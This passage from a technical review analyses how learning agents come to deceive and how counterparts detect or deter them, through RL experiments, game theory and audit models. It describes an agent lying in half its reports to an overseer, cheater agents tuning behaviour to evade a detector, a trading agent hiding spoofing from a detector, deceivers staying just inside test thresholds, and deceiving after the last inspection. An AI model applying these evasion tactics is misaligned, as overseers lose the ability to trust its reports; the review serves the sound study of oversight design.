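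Very large penalties cause a different problem, because a single detection can practically end deception whether or not it was worthwhile on average. If detection gave the policy-gradient agent from the earlier example a payoff of −10,000, one detection would lower x by about 50, making the chance of another deception practically zero. Designers often shrink or cap rewards to keep training stable, but a cap can remove the deterrent. With payoffs capped at −100, the −2,000 penalty becomes −100, and the agent learns that deception at a detection probability of 0.05 is worth 90 instead of −5. Rescaling methods such as PopArt, which *Reinforcement Learning* describes, avoid a fixed cap by adjusting the scale of the learning targets during training.

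Large penalties also interact with the agent's random exploration. Suppose suspicion has reached the point where a deception has a 0.65 chance of detection, and the penalty for detection is again 10,000. Q-learning values this round at 10, because its update uses the best available action, which is honesty. SARSA, a close relative of Q-learning, uses the action that the agent takes next. If random exploration makes the agent deceive in 5% of rounds, SARSA values the round at about −314. A SARSA agent therefore learns to keep suspicion low, so that its random deceptions are less likely to be detected.

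### Learning with a different attitude to risk

A designer can also change how much the agent minds bad outcomes. One simple way is to multiply every correction by a factor w when the outcome was worse than expected. The estimate then settles below the average payoff, and the break-even detection probability under the standard payoffs becomes

90 / (90 + 110 × w).

This is the usual 0.45 with w = 1, 0.21 with w = 3, and 0.08 with w = 10. The agent behaves as though the designer had raised the penalty.

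*Model-Free Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes a way to control an agent's attitude to risk with a single parameter. The experimenters trained five agents, each with a different value of the parameter, to choose between a certain and a random payoff. The agents ranged from risk-averse to risk-seeking as intended, but the one meant to be neutral was slightly risk-averse.

Such objectives make an agent more cautious about penalties it has received, but an agent that has never received one has no penalty in its experience to weigh more heavily. *Extreme Risk Mitigation in Reinforcement Learning using Extreme Value Theory* tries to address this problem with a statistical model of rare, extreme outcomes.

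### A reporting agent that lies in half its reports

Three experiments show what agents learned in practice. In all three, the agent received frequent feedback about detection, so none tested rare penalties, which are the hardest to learn from.

The first appeared in a LessWrong post that the forum's automated screening rejected. An agent called the Guide directed two builders and reported completed tasks to an overseer. The builders succeeded 90% of the time, so honest work was easy. A false report earned a reward of 100 if it passed and a penalty of 50 if the overseer caught it, and the overseer checked 30% of reports. After 5 million training steps, the Guide completed about 50 tasks and filed about 59 false reports per episode, so 54% of its reports were lies.

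The author had expected fewer than 10% and concluded that opportunity, more than need, leads agents to deceive. But this result already follows from the payoffs. A lie earns 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 50 = 55 on average, and lying stays profitable until the overseer checks two thirds of reports. An honest task earns about 90, but a false report needs no builder, so the Guide could lie while the builders worked. If each lie had replaced an honest task, lying would have increased the Guide's earnings only if the overseer checked fewer than one report in 15.

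The Guide did not learn to hold back or wait, because the risk was the same for every lie and lying was always worth the risk. The paper also argues that any imperfect oversight creates an incentive to deceive, but in this game an overseer who checked 70% of reports would remove the incentive while still missing 30% of lies.

The reported scores are also lower than the stated payoffs imply. Fifty honest tasks and 59 lies should earn about 8,300 per episode, but the Guide averaged 5,131. Early in training it scored −4,570, which the stated payoffs can hardly explain, so the environment probably had other penalties. A stricter version checked 66% of reports and deducted 150 for each lie it caught, which makes a lie worth −65 on average. About halfway through training, the agent in that version was still losing 1,920 per episode. The author took this as a sign that harsh oversight destroys performance,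 but an unfinished run cannot show that.

### Cheaters that learn when to cheat

*Adversarial Reinforcement Learning Framework for ESP Cheater Simulation* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2025) studies players who secretly see hidden information and try to pass as ordinary players. In one game, an agent collects five items on an 11-by-11 grid. Honest players see only the nine squares in front of them, while cheaters see the whole grid. The other game is blackjack, where cheaters see every card.

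After each game, a detector examines the complete record of play and estimates the probability D that a cheater produced it. The cheater's last reward then changes by λ × ln(1 − D), where λ sets the weight of the penalty. With λ = 1, the cheater loses 0.7 if D = 0.5 and 2.3 if D = 0.9. For comparison, all five items together are worth less than 5. The detector and the cheater take turns learning, so each adapts to the other.

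Park and colleagues trained an honest player and an unrestrained cheater, then froze both and trained a third network to decide, at each moment, how much the agent should follow each. With a heavier penalty on detection risk, cheaters on the grid took longer, less direct routes that resembled an honest player's search. In blackjack, they doubled their bets and surrendered less often.

Researchers often measure a detector by its AUROC, the probability that it gives a random cheater a higher score than a random honest player. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing. With λ at 1 or above, the AUROC fell to between 0.5 and 0.6. At 0.6, cheaters still kept 30–40% of the advantage that unrestrained cheating gave them. In blackjack, an unrestrained cheater won 0.70 bets per hand and an honest player lost 0.03, so a cheater at an AUROC of 0.6 would win about 0.2 bets per hand or slightly more.

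When the penalty was very light, training against a changing cheater improved the detector. On the grid, its AUROC against the unrestrained cheater rose from 0.80 to 0.94. A detector that stopped learning did worse, and cheaters facing it earned more at the same level of detectability.

These cheaters learned timing and gave up part of their gains to avoid detection. The experiment does not show that agents would discover switching on their own. Without the built-in structure, a cheater trained with λ = 3 behaved erratically, and the detector identified it almost perfectly. The cheaters also had more help than real ones, because they received the detector's exact score after each game. As Park and colleagues point out, a real player learns only whether a penalty followed.

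### A trader steered away from spoofing

Spoofing means placing orders in a financial market with the intention of cancelling them. A spoofer buys a stock and then places large bids just below the current price. Other traders take the bids for real demand and push the price up. The spoofer then sells and cancels the bids.

Byrd (2022), in *Learning Not to Spoof*, placed a Q-learning trader in a simulated market with about a thousand other traders. It could place and cancel orders and was rewarded for profit, but nobody told it to spoof. A neural network trained to recognise spoofing in sequences of 20 orders and cancellations gave its trading an average spoofing score of 0.755 on a scale from 0 to 1. A version of the trader that could not cancel orders scored almost zero but earned far less.

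Byrd then used the detector to guide training. One method multiplied the profit from each winning trade by one minus the detector's score. The other lowered the chance of choosing any action that would make the recent sequence look like spoofing. The detector also gives an immediate signal, while legal penalties for spoofing can arrive years later. The table gives average results per simulated day. The last column covers fast traders who predict prices from other people's orders, which makes them the main victims of spoofing.

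| Trader | Detector score | Its profit (dollars) | Result for order-book traders (dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cannot cancel orders | 0.000 | 405 | −1,776 |
| Unrestricted | 0.755 | 61,764 | −756,587 |
| Reduced reward | 0.072 | 19,987 | −86,130 |
| Adjusted action choice | 0.043 | 21,871 | −83,964 |

By the detector's measure, the guided traders learned restraint, but their effect on other traders suggests that they had not really stopped manipulating the market. Order-book traders lost almost 50 times as much to them as to the trader that could not cancel orders. The fastest order-book trader earned about 2,100 dollars a day against the trader that could not cancel, but lost 10,900 against the trader with the reduced reward and 14,800 against a trader that Byrd had programmed to spoof.

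The penalty also gave the agent little reason to become fully honest, because multiplying profit by one minus the score takes away part of the gain but adds no fine. Roughly, an unrestricted spoofer with a score of 0.755 would keep 24.5% of its $61,764, or about $15,100, which is still 37 times what the restricted trader earned. The agent did best by finding profitable trades with low scores, whether or not they were honest. Byrd acknowledges that the guidance can prevent only behaviour that the detector recognises.

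Training on a detector's score can teach concealment, as it did on unsolvable tasks in *Fixed or just hidden?* (2026). But *Avoiding AI Deception* (2025) found that a sufficiently sensitive lie detector can make language models more honest under suitable training.

Byrd's unrestricted trader also shows that a rare loss may do little to deter a learner. On a few days it lost enormous sums, probably because other traders accepted its fake orders before it could cancel them. It had trained for only ten simulated days and continued to spoof. Both guided versions avoided these losses.

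## Counterparts that infer deception from behaviour

In most of the games described so far, a programmed schedule or a separate detector determined whether a deception was detected. A counterpart can also detect deception itself, by predicting how an honest partner would behave and comparing that prediction with the behaviour it observes. Its chance of success then depends on how well each agent models the other.

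### Reasoning about the other side's reasoning

Theory of mind is the ability to model what others believe and want, and it can be nested. A house buyer may hide their enthusiasm because they expect the seller to raise the price, and a seller who expects this may ignore the buyer's apparent indifference. Researchers number the depth of such reasoning. An agent at depth −1 pursues its own payoff without modelling anyone. An agent at depth 0 assumes that its partner is at depth −1 and infers the partner's wishes from its choices. An agent at depth 1 assumes a partner at depth 0, so it can predict how its own actions will change the partner's beliefs. Agents at greater depths likewise assume a partner one level below their own.

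In this scheme, an agent cannot recognise a partner that reasons more deeply than it assumes. Suppose a depth-0 agent considers three kinds of partner, all at depth −1. Each observation shifts probability among the three, but no amount of evidence can make the agent believe in a depth-1 partner, because that is not one of the kinds it considers. Adding the depth-1 partner is difficult because a complete model of it would contain a model of the agent, including the agent's beliefs about its partner. Those beliefs would now have to include the depth-1 partner, and so on without end. An agent that reasons to any finite depth can therefore meet a deceiver that it cannot represent.

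### Buyers who disguise their preferences

*A (Dis-)information Theory of Revealed and Unrevealed Preferences* (Alon, Schulz and colleagues, 2023) simulates a buyer and a seller who meet once. An apple and an orange lie at the ends of two corridors. The buyer's values for the two fruits add up to 10, as do the two walking distances and the two prices. The buyer first walks to one fruit and eats it, gaining its value minus the distance. The seller sees the choice and the distances but not the values, then sets a price for each fruit. Finally, the buyer buys one fruit, gaining its value minus its price, and the seller earns the price.

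Suppose the apple is 2 steps away and the orange 8, and the buyer values the apple at 1 and the orange at 9. Assume also that nobody makes random errors, although the simulated buyers sometimes do. A depth −1 buyer walks to the orange and gains 1. A depth-0 seller infers that the orange is worth at least 8 to this buyer and charges 8 for it, so the buyer gains 1 more, for a total of 2.

A depth-1 buyer foresees this and walks to the apple instead, losing 1. The seller now believes that the apple is worth between 2 and 10 to the buyer, so the seller's best price is 5 for each fruit. The buyer gets the orange for 5 and gains 4, for a net payoff of 3. The buyer misleads the seller because it maximises its own payoff while predicting what the seller will infer, not because anyone programmed it to mislead.

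A depth-2 seller expects such feints. When one fruit is very close, the depth-1 buyer takes it whatever its tastes, so the seller learns nothing from the choice and prices both fruits the same. A long walk to the farther fruit becomes much stronger evidence that the buyer wants it. In the example, a depth-1 buyer would walk to the orange only if it valued the orange above 9.5, so a depth-2 seller who saw that walk would charge about 9.5.

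This scepticism prevents a false belief, but the seller still does not know what the buyer wants, so the feinting buyer still gets its orange for 5. Scepticism also reduces what the seller earns from naive buyers. The depth −1 buyer who values the orange at 9 would walk to it, find it priced at 9.5, and buy the apple for 0.5 instead. A more trusting seller would have earned 8 from the same buyer.

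Reasoning at greater depth brings little further benefit. A depth-3 buyer mostly behaves like a depth-1 buyer, because the sceptical seller would heavily overcharge it for its favourite fruit if it chose openly. The computation needed for planning also grows exponentially with depth. With three possible kinds of partner, an agent at depth 3 must solve 27 planning problems. Alon and colleagues cite an estimate that people reason to a depth of about 1.6 on average.

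### Noticing a deception without understanding it

A depth-0 seller could not copy the depth-2 seller's scepticism, because it cannot represent a buyer who feints. *ℵ-IPOMDP* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2026) gives such agents another defence. IPOMDP stands for interactive partially observable Markov decision process, a standard framework for planning around other agents. An agent with this defence can notice that its partner's behaviour matches no kind of agent it can represent, even if it cannot tell what the partner is trying to do.

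The main test is a repeated ultimatum game. In each of 12 rounds, a sender has 1 unit of money and offers the receiver a share, in steps of 0.1. If the receiver accepts, both keep their shares, and if it refuses, both get nothing. The receiver is at depth 0 and knows three kinds of sender. One makes random offers. The other two bargain, starting near zero and offering more after a refusal and less after an acceptance. One of these wants to keep at least 0.1 for itself, and the other at least 0.5. The receiver does best by refusing a bargainer's low offers until they improve. It should accept everything from a random sender, because refusing doesn't affect that sender's later offers.

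A depth-1 sender exploits this by posing as random. It opens with a fairly high offer, which a bargainer would almost never make, and then drops to low ones. The receiver can't detect the change by ordinary inference because a random sender is equally likely to produce any particular series of offers. Twelve offers of 0.1 have the same probability, (1/11)^12, as any varied series. The receiver therefore keeps believing that the sender is random and accepting low offers. The sender keeps 40% more than the receiver expects if its minimum is 0.1, and 70% more if its minimum is 0.5.

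The total still exposes the sender. Twelve random offers would total 6 on average, with a standard deviation of about 1.1, so a total of 1.2 is more than four standard deviations below that average. The defence uses such clues in five steps.

1. For each kind of sender it knows, the receiver simulates 200 series of offers up to the current round, along with the total reward it would have earned from each.
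2. It compresses the real series of offers with gzip, an ordinary file-compression program. Repetitive series compress more than varied ones. The real series passes if its compression ratio lies between the δ and 1 − δ percentiles of the simulated ratios.
3. It checks whether its real total reward lies between the ω and 1 − ω percentiles of the simulated totals.
4. It rules out any kind of sender that fails either test, for the rest of the game.
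5. If no kind of sender is left, it declares an anomaly, sets its beliefs aside and refuses every further offer.

With δ or ω at 0.1, the middle 80% of simulated results pass, and at 0.3 only the middle 40% do, so higher values make the tests stricter. If a partner's behaviour does not depend on what happened before, a simpler test can replace compression. It requires the observed share of each action to be within a fraction δ of its predicted probability, so a higher δ makes this test more lenient. For an action with a predicted probability of 0.5 and δ at 0.2, any share from 0.4 to 0.6 passes.

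The final step is a grim trigger, a policy of permanent retaliation. It is the exposure penalty in this game, and the receiver loses its own income by imposing it. The threat deters the depth-1 sender because the sender can simulate the receiver and predict that it will retaliate.

### How the defence changes offers and payoffs

The deceivers still posed as random senders, but they varied their offers more and could no longer make only low offers. With δ at 0.1 and ω at 0.3, the ratio of the sender's total to the receiver's fell by more than 40%. With both parameters at 0.3, the sender with the lower minimum set off the alarm after six rounds, and the ratio was still below its level without the defence.

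Refusals reduce both players' rewards, so a more equal split does not always increase the receiver's reward. The table gives the receiver's average reward per round.

| Sender | Without the defence | With the defence |
|---|---|---|
| Genuinely random | about 0.5 | about 0.4 at lenient settings, far less at strict ones |
| Deceiver that wants to keep at least 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 at the best settings, below 0.05 at some others |
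| Deceiver that wants to keep at least 0.5 | 0.1 | above 0.1 only with δ and ω both at 0.1 |

A rough calculation shows why the defence affects the third sender most. To pass the reward test at the end of a full game with ω at 0.1, a sender has to let the receiver collect about 4.6 units, or 0.38 per round. The third sender values only what it keeps above 0.5, so it would gain about 0.12 per round, while the deceiver with the lower minimum would gain 0.52. Stricter settings would reduce the third sender's gain to nearly zero, and in the simulations it engaged with the receiver only at lenient settings.

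The defence is worthwhile for the receiver only if deceivers are common. At lenient settings it lowers the receiver's payoff by about 0.1 per round against a random sender, and at best it raises the payoff by about 0.1 per round against the deceiver with the lower minimum. If these were the only two kinds of sender, deceivers would have to be at least as common as random senders for the receiver to break even. The defence would help the receiver more if deceivers could choose their victims and avoided receivers known to retaliate.

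### A zero-sum game

The second test is a game in which one player's gain is the other's loss. Chance selects one of two payoff tables, which then applies for 12 rounds. The row player may know which one it is, but the column player does not, and neither sees any payoffs until the end. These are the row player's payoffs:

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game 1, top row | 4 | 0 | 2 |
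| Game 1, bottom row | 4 | 0 | −2 |
| Game 2, top row | 0 | 4 | −2 |
| Game 2, bottom row | 0 | 4 | 2 |

Suppose Game 1 applies and the row player knows it. A depth −1 row player expects each column to be equally likely and plays the top row, which yields 2 points on average, versus 0.67 for the bottom row. A depth-0 column player sees this, infers Game 1 and plays the middle column, so neither player gains. A depth-1 row player opens with the bottom row instead, as a naive player would in Game 2. The column player wrongly infers Game 2, plays left and loses 4 points. With this bluff, the two players' rewards differed by 7 points on average, and the largest possible difference in a round is 8.

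A depth-2 column player recognises the bluff and plays right, which takes 2 points from the row player each time. The depth-1 row player cannot represent such an opponent and attributes the odd choices to random error.

With the defence, the row player cannot see its rewards, so it uses the frequency test to notice that its opponent's choices do not fit a depth-0 player. It then switches to minimax, the action with the best worst case. In Game 1 this is the top row, which yields at least 0, while the bottom row can yield −2. The column player's best reply is the middle column, and both players get 0. The defensive policy here amounts to honest play, and the victim loses nothing by it, whereas a receiver who refuses offers in the ultimatum game gives up money that both sides could have had.

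### False alarms and over-suspicion

The receiver often cut off genuinely random senders. It did so in somewhat less than half of games with δ and ω both at 0.1, and in almost all games at strict settings. Errors build up because the receiver repeats the tests every round and cuts off the sender after a single failure. With ω at 0.1, a genuinely random sender has roughly a one-in-five chance of failing the reward test in any round. The sequential tests described earlier avoid this buildup by capping the chance of ever accusing an honest party.

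An anomaly is weak evidence of deception, because a partner may behave unusually for innocent reasons. The reward test has an upper limit as well as a lower one, so even an unexpectedly generous sender can fail it. Alon and colleagues suggest replacing the yes-or-no verdict with a graded measure of fit, and note that if the players can communicate, one could warn the other before retaliating.

Reasoning too deeply can also cause over-suspicion. Alon, Schulz and colleagues (2024), in *(Mal)adaptive Mentalizing in the Cognitive Hierarchy, and Its Link to Paranoia*, tested a depth-2 receiver in a similar ultimatum game. It did better than a depth-0 receiver against the depth-1 deceiver it was designed for. But because it accounted for deceivers posing as random senders, it took about five rounds to recognise a truly random sender, while a depth-0 receiver took two.

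The receiver did worst against simple bargainers. Their very low opening offers did not look like a depth-1 deceiver's, so the receiver mistook the bargainers for random senders and accepted almost every offer. Bargainers raise their offers only after a refusal, so the receiver never saw the evidence that would have corrected its mistake. The same thing happens to a learning agent that gets caught early and never tries deception again.

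Alon and colleagues propose this as a possible mechanism for paranoia, though their evidence comes only from simulations. The suspicion also depended on how predictable the other players were. When everyone's choices were very noisy, the depth-2 receiver attributed random offers to innocent error.

Language models acting as counterparts also misjudge whom to suspect. *Triadic Werewolf* (2026) studies a version of Werewolf, a game in which some players are secretly Werewolves, that adds a Jester who wants to be voted out. Average suspicion was 0.65 to 0.81 for Jesters and Werewolves and 0.22 to 0.51 for honest roles, so the models picked up signs of deception. But they could not tell the two kinds of deceiver apart, and they tended to suspect honest players too much and skilled liars too little.

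Models can also retaliate against a partner without working out why it defected, much as the receiver does after an anomaly. In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025), models reasoned less about an opponent's motives after it had defected. Google's Gemini retaliated 84.9% of the time even when it did not model the opponent. The language-model investigator in *AVCORP* (2026) forms beliefs about another player's beliefs only if it strongly suspects that player.

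### Deceivers who know the test

The depth-1 sender knows how the receiver's tests work and can predict exactly when the alarm will go off. The defence therefore leads it to learn what is in effect a new form of deception. It stays just inside the limits and sets off the alarm only when doing so brings more reward. Alon and colleagues describe this as an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that people game a measure once someone uses it to control them.

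A deceiver that knows the test is still constrained by it, because it can profit only by departing from the behaviour it imitates. A sender that copied a random sender perfectly would usually pass both tests at lenient settings, but it would also give away half of its money. The reward test is especially hard to evade because it measures the victim's loss directly. However, the threat of refusal weakens towards the end of the game, when the sender has little future income to lose.

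### Learners that never suspect

Many counterparts have no such means of detecting deception. People are generally poor at spotting lies and assume by default that others tell the truth, according to a theory that *A Dynamic Epistemic Logic with Lying and Theory of Mind Limitations* describes. The opponents that Ahmadi and colleagues study are simpler still, because they only count past actions and never become suspicious.

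Over T rounds against such an opponent, the deception bonus is

(best total payoff from any sequence of actions) − T × (payoff per round from the best announced strategy).

The opponent knows the probabilities in the announced strategy and responds to them as well as it can, so ordinary unpredictability does not count as deception.

In one of the paper's games, the deceiver plays up or down and the learner plays left, middle or right. Each cell gives the deceiver's payoff first.

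| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up | −1, 1 | 1, −1 | 0, slightly above 0 |
| Down | 1, −1 | −1, 1 | 0, slightly above 0 |

The learner plays whichever column would have earned it the most against all the deceiver's past actions, and chooses left in the first round. The deceiver alternates between down and up, starting with down, and wins 1 in the first round. After each down, the middle column looks best to the learner, so the deceiver plays up and wins 1. After each up, the deceiver has played both actions equally often, and the learner plays right, which gives the deceiver nothing. Over 100 rounds the deceiver wins 51. The best announced strategy is an even mix of up and down, which earns 0, so the deception bonus is at least 51.

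The learner loses every second round and never reacts. A frequency test would not help it, because the deceiver plays each action half the time, as a fair coin would on average. The gzip test would catch the deceiver because strict alternation compresses easily, and the reward test would catch it because the learner's total keeps falling behind what it expects. The learner can use neither test because it keeps only counts, without the order of play or its own losses.

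The bonus is zero if one action is best for the opponent whatever the deceiver does, and it can be arbitrarily large if payoffs have no limit. Ahmadi and colleagues measured the average bonus in random games with payoffs between −1 and 1, running 500 trials for each setting. In zero-sum games, it was substantial and grew with the number of actions. In games where both players could gain, it was consistently small and roughly flat as actions were added. In both types, it grew roughly in proportion to the number of rounds.

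The earlier result that the best deceptive payoff is NP-hard to approximate within a constant factor holds even in zero-sum games, as does a similar hardness result for getting within T^α of that payoff, where T is the number of rounds and α is any number between 0 and 1. With 10,000 rounds and α at 0.5, the allowed error is 100. The proof builds a game around a logic puzzle, and the deceiver gets a large payoff only if its earlier actions form a solution. In another of the paper's games, a deceiver with five actions has to prepare for 12,900 rounds before the learner makes the one mistake worth exploiting.

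These are worst cases, so they offer a counterpart little protection in practice. If the deceiver has only a few actions, or the counterpart remembers only the last few rounds, a computer can find the deceiver's best sequence of actions exactly. With three actions and 25 rounds, this takes a table of roughly 16,000 entries. A counterpart can protect itself more reliably by changing how it learns. Ahmadi and colleagues cite earlier work that identifies learning rules which leave no deception bonus, so a counterpart that uses one does not need to look for signs of deception.

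## Counterparts that choose how closely to check

Most of the counterparts described so far could look for deception without spending time or money. Checking usually takes one or the other, so a counterpart also has to decide how often to check. The detection probability then depends on how much deception the counterpart expects, and the amount of deception depends on how often the deceiver expects a check.

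### The inspection game

The standard model of this situation is the inspection game, in which one player decides whether to break a rule and the other decides whether to inspect. *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game* (Ishikawa and Fontanari, 2025) describes it with four numbers. A violator gains g and, if inspected, also loses a penalty p (not a probability). The inspector loses k by inspecting and gains r if the inspection finds a violation. In this model, p is larger than g, and r is larger than k. Each cell gives the potential violator's payoff first.

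| | Inspect | Do not inspect |
|---|---|---|
| Violate | g − p, r − k | g, 0 |
| Comply | 0, −k | 0, 0 |

If the first player always violated, the inspector would always inspect. The first player would then comply, the inspector would stop inspecting, and violating would again benefit the first player. The only stable outcome is a mixed equilibrium, in which each player randomises with probabilities that leave the other indifferent between its two actions.

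Let x be the probability of a violation and y the probability of an inspection. Inspecting earns xr − k on average and not inspecting earns 0, so the inspector is indifferent when

x = k/r.

Violating earns g − yp on average and complying earns 0, so the first player is indifferent when

y = g/p.

Each player's probability depends only on the other player's payoffs. Doubling the penalty therefore halves the inspection rate and leaves the violation rate unchanged. At the old inspection rate, the heavier penalty would deter every violation, but inspecting would then lose money, so the inspector cuts back until violating is as attractive as before.

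The political scientist George Tsebelis used the game to illustrate what he called the Robinson Crusoe fallacy, the mistake of treating a responsive opponent as a fixed risk. The break-even rule assumes that the risk is fixed.

The numbers in this example come from the simulated market of Lei and colleagues. For a seller under warrant, an undetected false claim earns 2 dollars more than an honest sale (g), and a successful challenge costs 8 dollars (p). For the buyer, k is 1 and r is 8. In equilibrium, sellers misreport one sale in eight and buyers challenge one in four, which is the break-even detection probability. The table shows how making one change at a time affects the equilibrium.

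| Change | False claims | Challenges | Undetected false claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.5% | 25% | 9.4% |
| Penalty doubled, platform keeps the extra | 12.5% | 12.5% | 10.9% |
| Penalty doubled, buyer receives the extra | 6.3% | 12.5% | 5.5% |
| Gain from a false claim doubled | 12.5% | 50% | 6.3% |
| Cost of a challenge halved | 6.3% | 25% | 4.7% |
| Challenges miss half of false claims | 25% | 50% | 18.8% |

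A larger penalty reduces misreporting only if it also gives buyers more reason to check. Otherwise it slightly increases the number of false claims that nobody detects. The last row uses an idea from *Inspection and crime prevention* (2013), which adds a parameter for the efficiency of inspection. If a check finds a violation with probability λ, the violation rate becomes k/(λr) and the inspection rate becomes g/(λp), so less reliable checks increase both rates.

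Penalizing the checker for checking honest players also increases violations. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) derives the same kind of equilibrium for an AI model and an AI auditor, where the auditor loses an extra f for each audit of a good answer. The violation rate is then (k + f)/(r + f). In the market, an extra charge of 1 dollar per mistaken challenge would raise misreporting from 12.5% to 22%.

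The sellers in the market misreported far less often under warrants than the equilibrium predicts, so these figures are not forecasts of how language models behave.

### Players that learn instead of calculating

The equilibrium assumes both players reason perfectly. Ishikawa and Fontanari replace them with two populations, citizens and inspectors, whose members copy others who earn more. In very large populations, violations spread when the inspection rate is below g/p and decline when it is higher. Inspections spread when the violation rate is above k/r and decline when it is lower.

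The two rates follow each other up and down in endless cycles, and the average violation rate over a full cycle is exactly k/r. The paradox therefore does not require rational players. A heavier penalty can make the cycles more extreme. In one of the paper's examples, the penalty is very large and almost every citizen violates at the peaks.

The penalty matters more in finite populations, where chance can eliminate a behaviour. Ishikawa and Fontanari simulated 1,000 citizens and 100 inspectors, starting with half of the citizens violating and half of the inspectors inspecting. Violations almost always died out when the penalty was either very large or only slightly larger than the gain. Violations were most likely to take over when the penalty was moderate.

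With a very large penalty, violations fall so close to zero during the cycle that the last violators disappear by chance. With a light penalty, inspection spreads until every inspector inspects, and violations then die out.

This is weak support for heavy penalties in games with learning agents. The players in this model only imitate each other, so a behaviour that dies out can never return, whereas a reinforcement learning agent usually keeps trying other actions at random. The high-penalty result also depends on how the model scales learning. It divides each payoff difference by the largest one in the game, so a huge penalty makes inspectors very slow to change their behaviour, while punished violators still switch quickly.

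If inspectors are extremely rare compared with citizens, the outcome depends on the initial violation rate and no longer on the penalty or the gain. Suppose k/r is 0.25. If 10% of citizens violate at first, inspecting loses money, so the inspectors quickly stop and violations spread to everyone. If 50% violate at first, all inspectors soon inspect and violations die out, so the population that starts with more violations ends up with fewer.

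### Announcing the policy first

The inspector in the basic game cannot promise to keep inspecting once violations become rare. Das, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents*, study an authority that announces its audit probabilities before anyone acts and then keeps to them. They prove that, with this commitment, a larger penalty or a cheaper audit can only help the authority. If the penalty doubles, the authority can halve its audit probability, which leaves everyone's incentives unchanged and spends less on audits.

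In their example, half of the applicants for a payment qualify for a low amount of 1 and half for a high amount of 2. An applicant who falsely claims the high amount loses 4 if audited, and each audit costs the authority 1. An applicant who qualifies for the low amount gets 1 by being honest and, on average, 2 minus four times the audit probability by lying. Everyone is therefore honest if the authority audits more than a quarter of high claims, but every low applicant lies if it audits less than that.

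The authority's payoff per applicant approaches 1.875 as the audit probability falls towards one quarter. At exactly one quarter, low applicants are indifferent between lying and telling the truth, and if they all lie the payoff drops to 0.25. The authority should therefore audit slightly more than one quarter of the time. With a penalty of 8 instead of 4, the threshold would be one eighth and the payoff could approach 1.94. A larger penalty still reduces auditing, as it does in the inspection game, but here nobody lies at either penalty.

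A fixed audit budget makes this harder, because the same audits cover a smaller share of claims when more people lie. With 100 applicants, auditing slightly more than a quarter of the 50 honest high claims takes about 13 audits. If all 100 applicants claim the high amount, 13 audits cover only 13% of claims, and lying is worth about 1.5. Das and colleagues show that this outcome remains an equilibrium under any audit policy unless the budget exceeds 25 audits. So the authority needs enough capacity to deter everyone at once, although it would use only about half of it when applicants are honest.

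### A few inspections over many periods

Arms control inspectors often have a fixed number of visits to spread over a longer time. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2016) analyses a game in which the other player sees each inspection and knows how many remain. An inspection in the same period as a violation always detects it and ends the game. Suppose that player gains 1 from an undetected violation and loses b from a detected one.

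With m inspections over n periods, the probability of an inspection in the first period is

s(n − 1, m − 1) / s(n, m),

where s(n, m) is the sum of C(n, i) × b^(m−i) for i from 0 to m, and C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i periods out of n. The inspector uses the same formula in later periods, with the periods and inspections that remain. If detection only ends the game and costs nothing more, b is 0 and the probability is simply m/n. With a single inspection, the formula gives every period except the last a probability of 1/(n + b), and the last period receives the rest.

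The inspector saves the inspection because the other player can violate safely once it has been used. A larger penalty lets a smaller chance of inspection deter early violations, so the inspector can wait until the last period more often.

This plan does not depend on how many violations have already gone unnoticed, which the inspector could not know. Von Stengel proves that this holds only if the penalty for each violation is proportional to its gain. A designer who uses a flat fine for violations of very different value would lose this simplification.

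The effect of the penalty again depends on what the inspector gains from detection. Suppose there are three periods, one inspection and one planned violation. If the inspector gains whatever the violator loses, raising b from 0 to 1 lowers the probability of a violation in the first period from 1/3 to 1/4. But a detected violation may be bad for the inspector, because it shows that the inspections failed to deter the violator. If it is half as bad for the inspector as an undetected one, the paradox returns, and the first-period probability is 0.4 for any b.

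The inspector can escape the paradox by announcing the inspection probabilities and letting a verifiable random device decide when to inspect. The probabilities stay the same, but the other player now complies as long as an inspection remains and violates only when none is left. Until then, the other player is in fact indifferent between complying and violating, but the inspector could break the tie with a slightly higher probability of inspection. The table gives the results for three periods, one inspection and one planned violation.

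| Cost of a detected violation, b | Inspection in period 1 | In period 2 | In period 3 | Chance of a violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 33% | 33% | 67% |
| 1 | 25% | 25% | 50% | 50% |
| 4 | 14% | 14% | 71% | 29% |

When the inspector announces the plan, a larger penalty reduces violations even though no inspection catches one. If b is 1 and a detected violation gives the inspector a loss of 0.5, the announcement lowers the inspector's expected loss from 0.8 to 0.5.

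The remaining violations all happen after the last inspection. So if a game limits how many times the checker can inspect, and lets the agent see how many inspections are left, the agent should stay honest for long stretches and then deceive.

### Warnings that can be wrong

A counterpart may also receive warnings from a detector that makes mistakes, and must then decide when to believe them. *Modeling and Analysis of Leaky Deception using Signaling Games with Evidence* (Pawlick, Colbert and Zhu, 2018) models this decision in four steps.

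1. A sender privately learns which of two states is true.
2. The sender sends a message that names one of the states, truthfully or not.
3. A detector raises an alarm with probability β if the message is false and α if it is true. These are its true and false positive rates.
4. The receiver sees the message and whether there was an alarm, then guesses the state.

The receiver gains by guessing correctly, and the sender gains when the receiver guesses wrong. The message is "cheap talk", meaning that lying does not in itself reduce the sender's payoff. Neither player controls the detector.

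Full honesty cannot be an equilibrium in this game if the detector sometimes raises false alarms. If every message were true, every alarm would be false, so the receiver would ignore alarms and believe everything. The sender could then lie and always succeed. Consistent lying cannot be an equilibrium either, because the receiver could reverse every message.

Pawlick and colleagues apply the model to computer security, where the deceiver is the defender of a network. Each system is either a production system, which does real work, or a honeypot, a decoy for attackers. Production systems normally look active and honeypots inactive, but the defender can fake either appearance. An attacker wants to attack production systems and avoid honeypots.

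In one numerical case, attacking a production system is worth 15 more to the attacker than withdrawing, and withdrawing from a honeypot is worth 22 more than attacking it. The detector catches 90% of faked appearances and wrongly flags 30% of genuine ones. If every system looks active and a share h of them are honeypots, the attacker should withdraw after an alarm when

h × 0.9 × 22 > (1 − h) × 0.3 × 15,

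or when h is above about 0.19. Similar comparisons give the other boundaries.

| Share of honeypots | Defender | Attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.09 | Makes all systems look active, or all inactive | Always attacks |
| 0.09 to 0.19 | Makes all systems look active | Always attacks |
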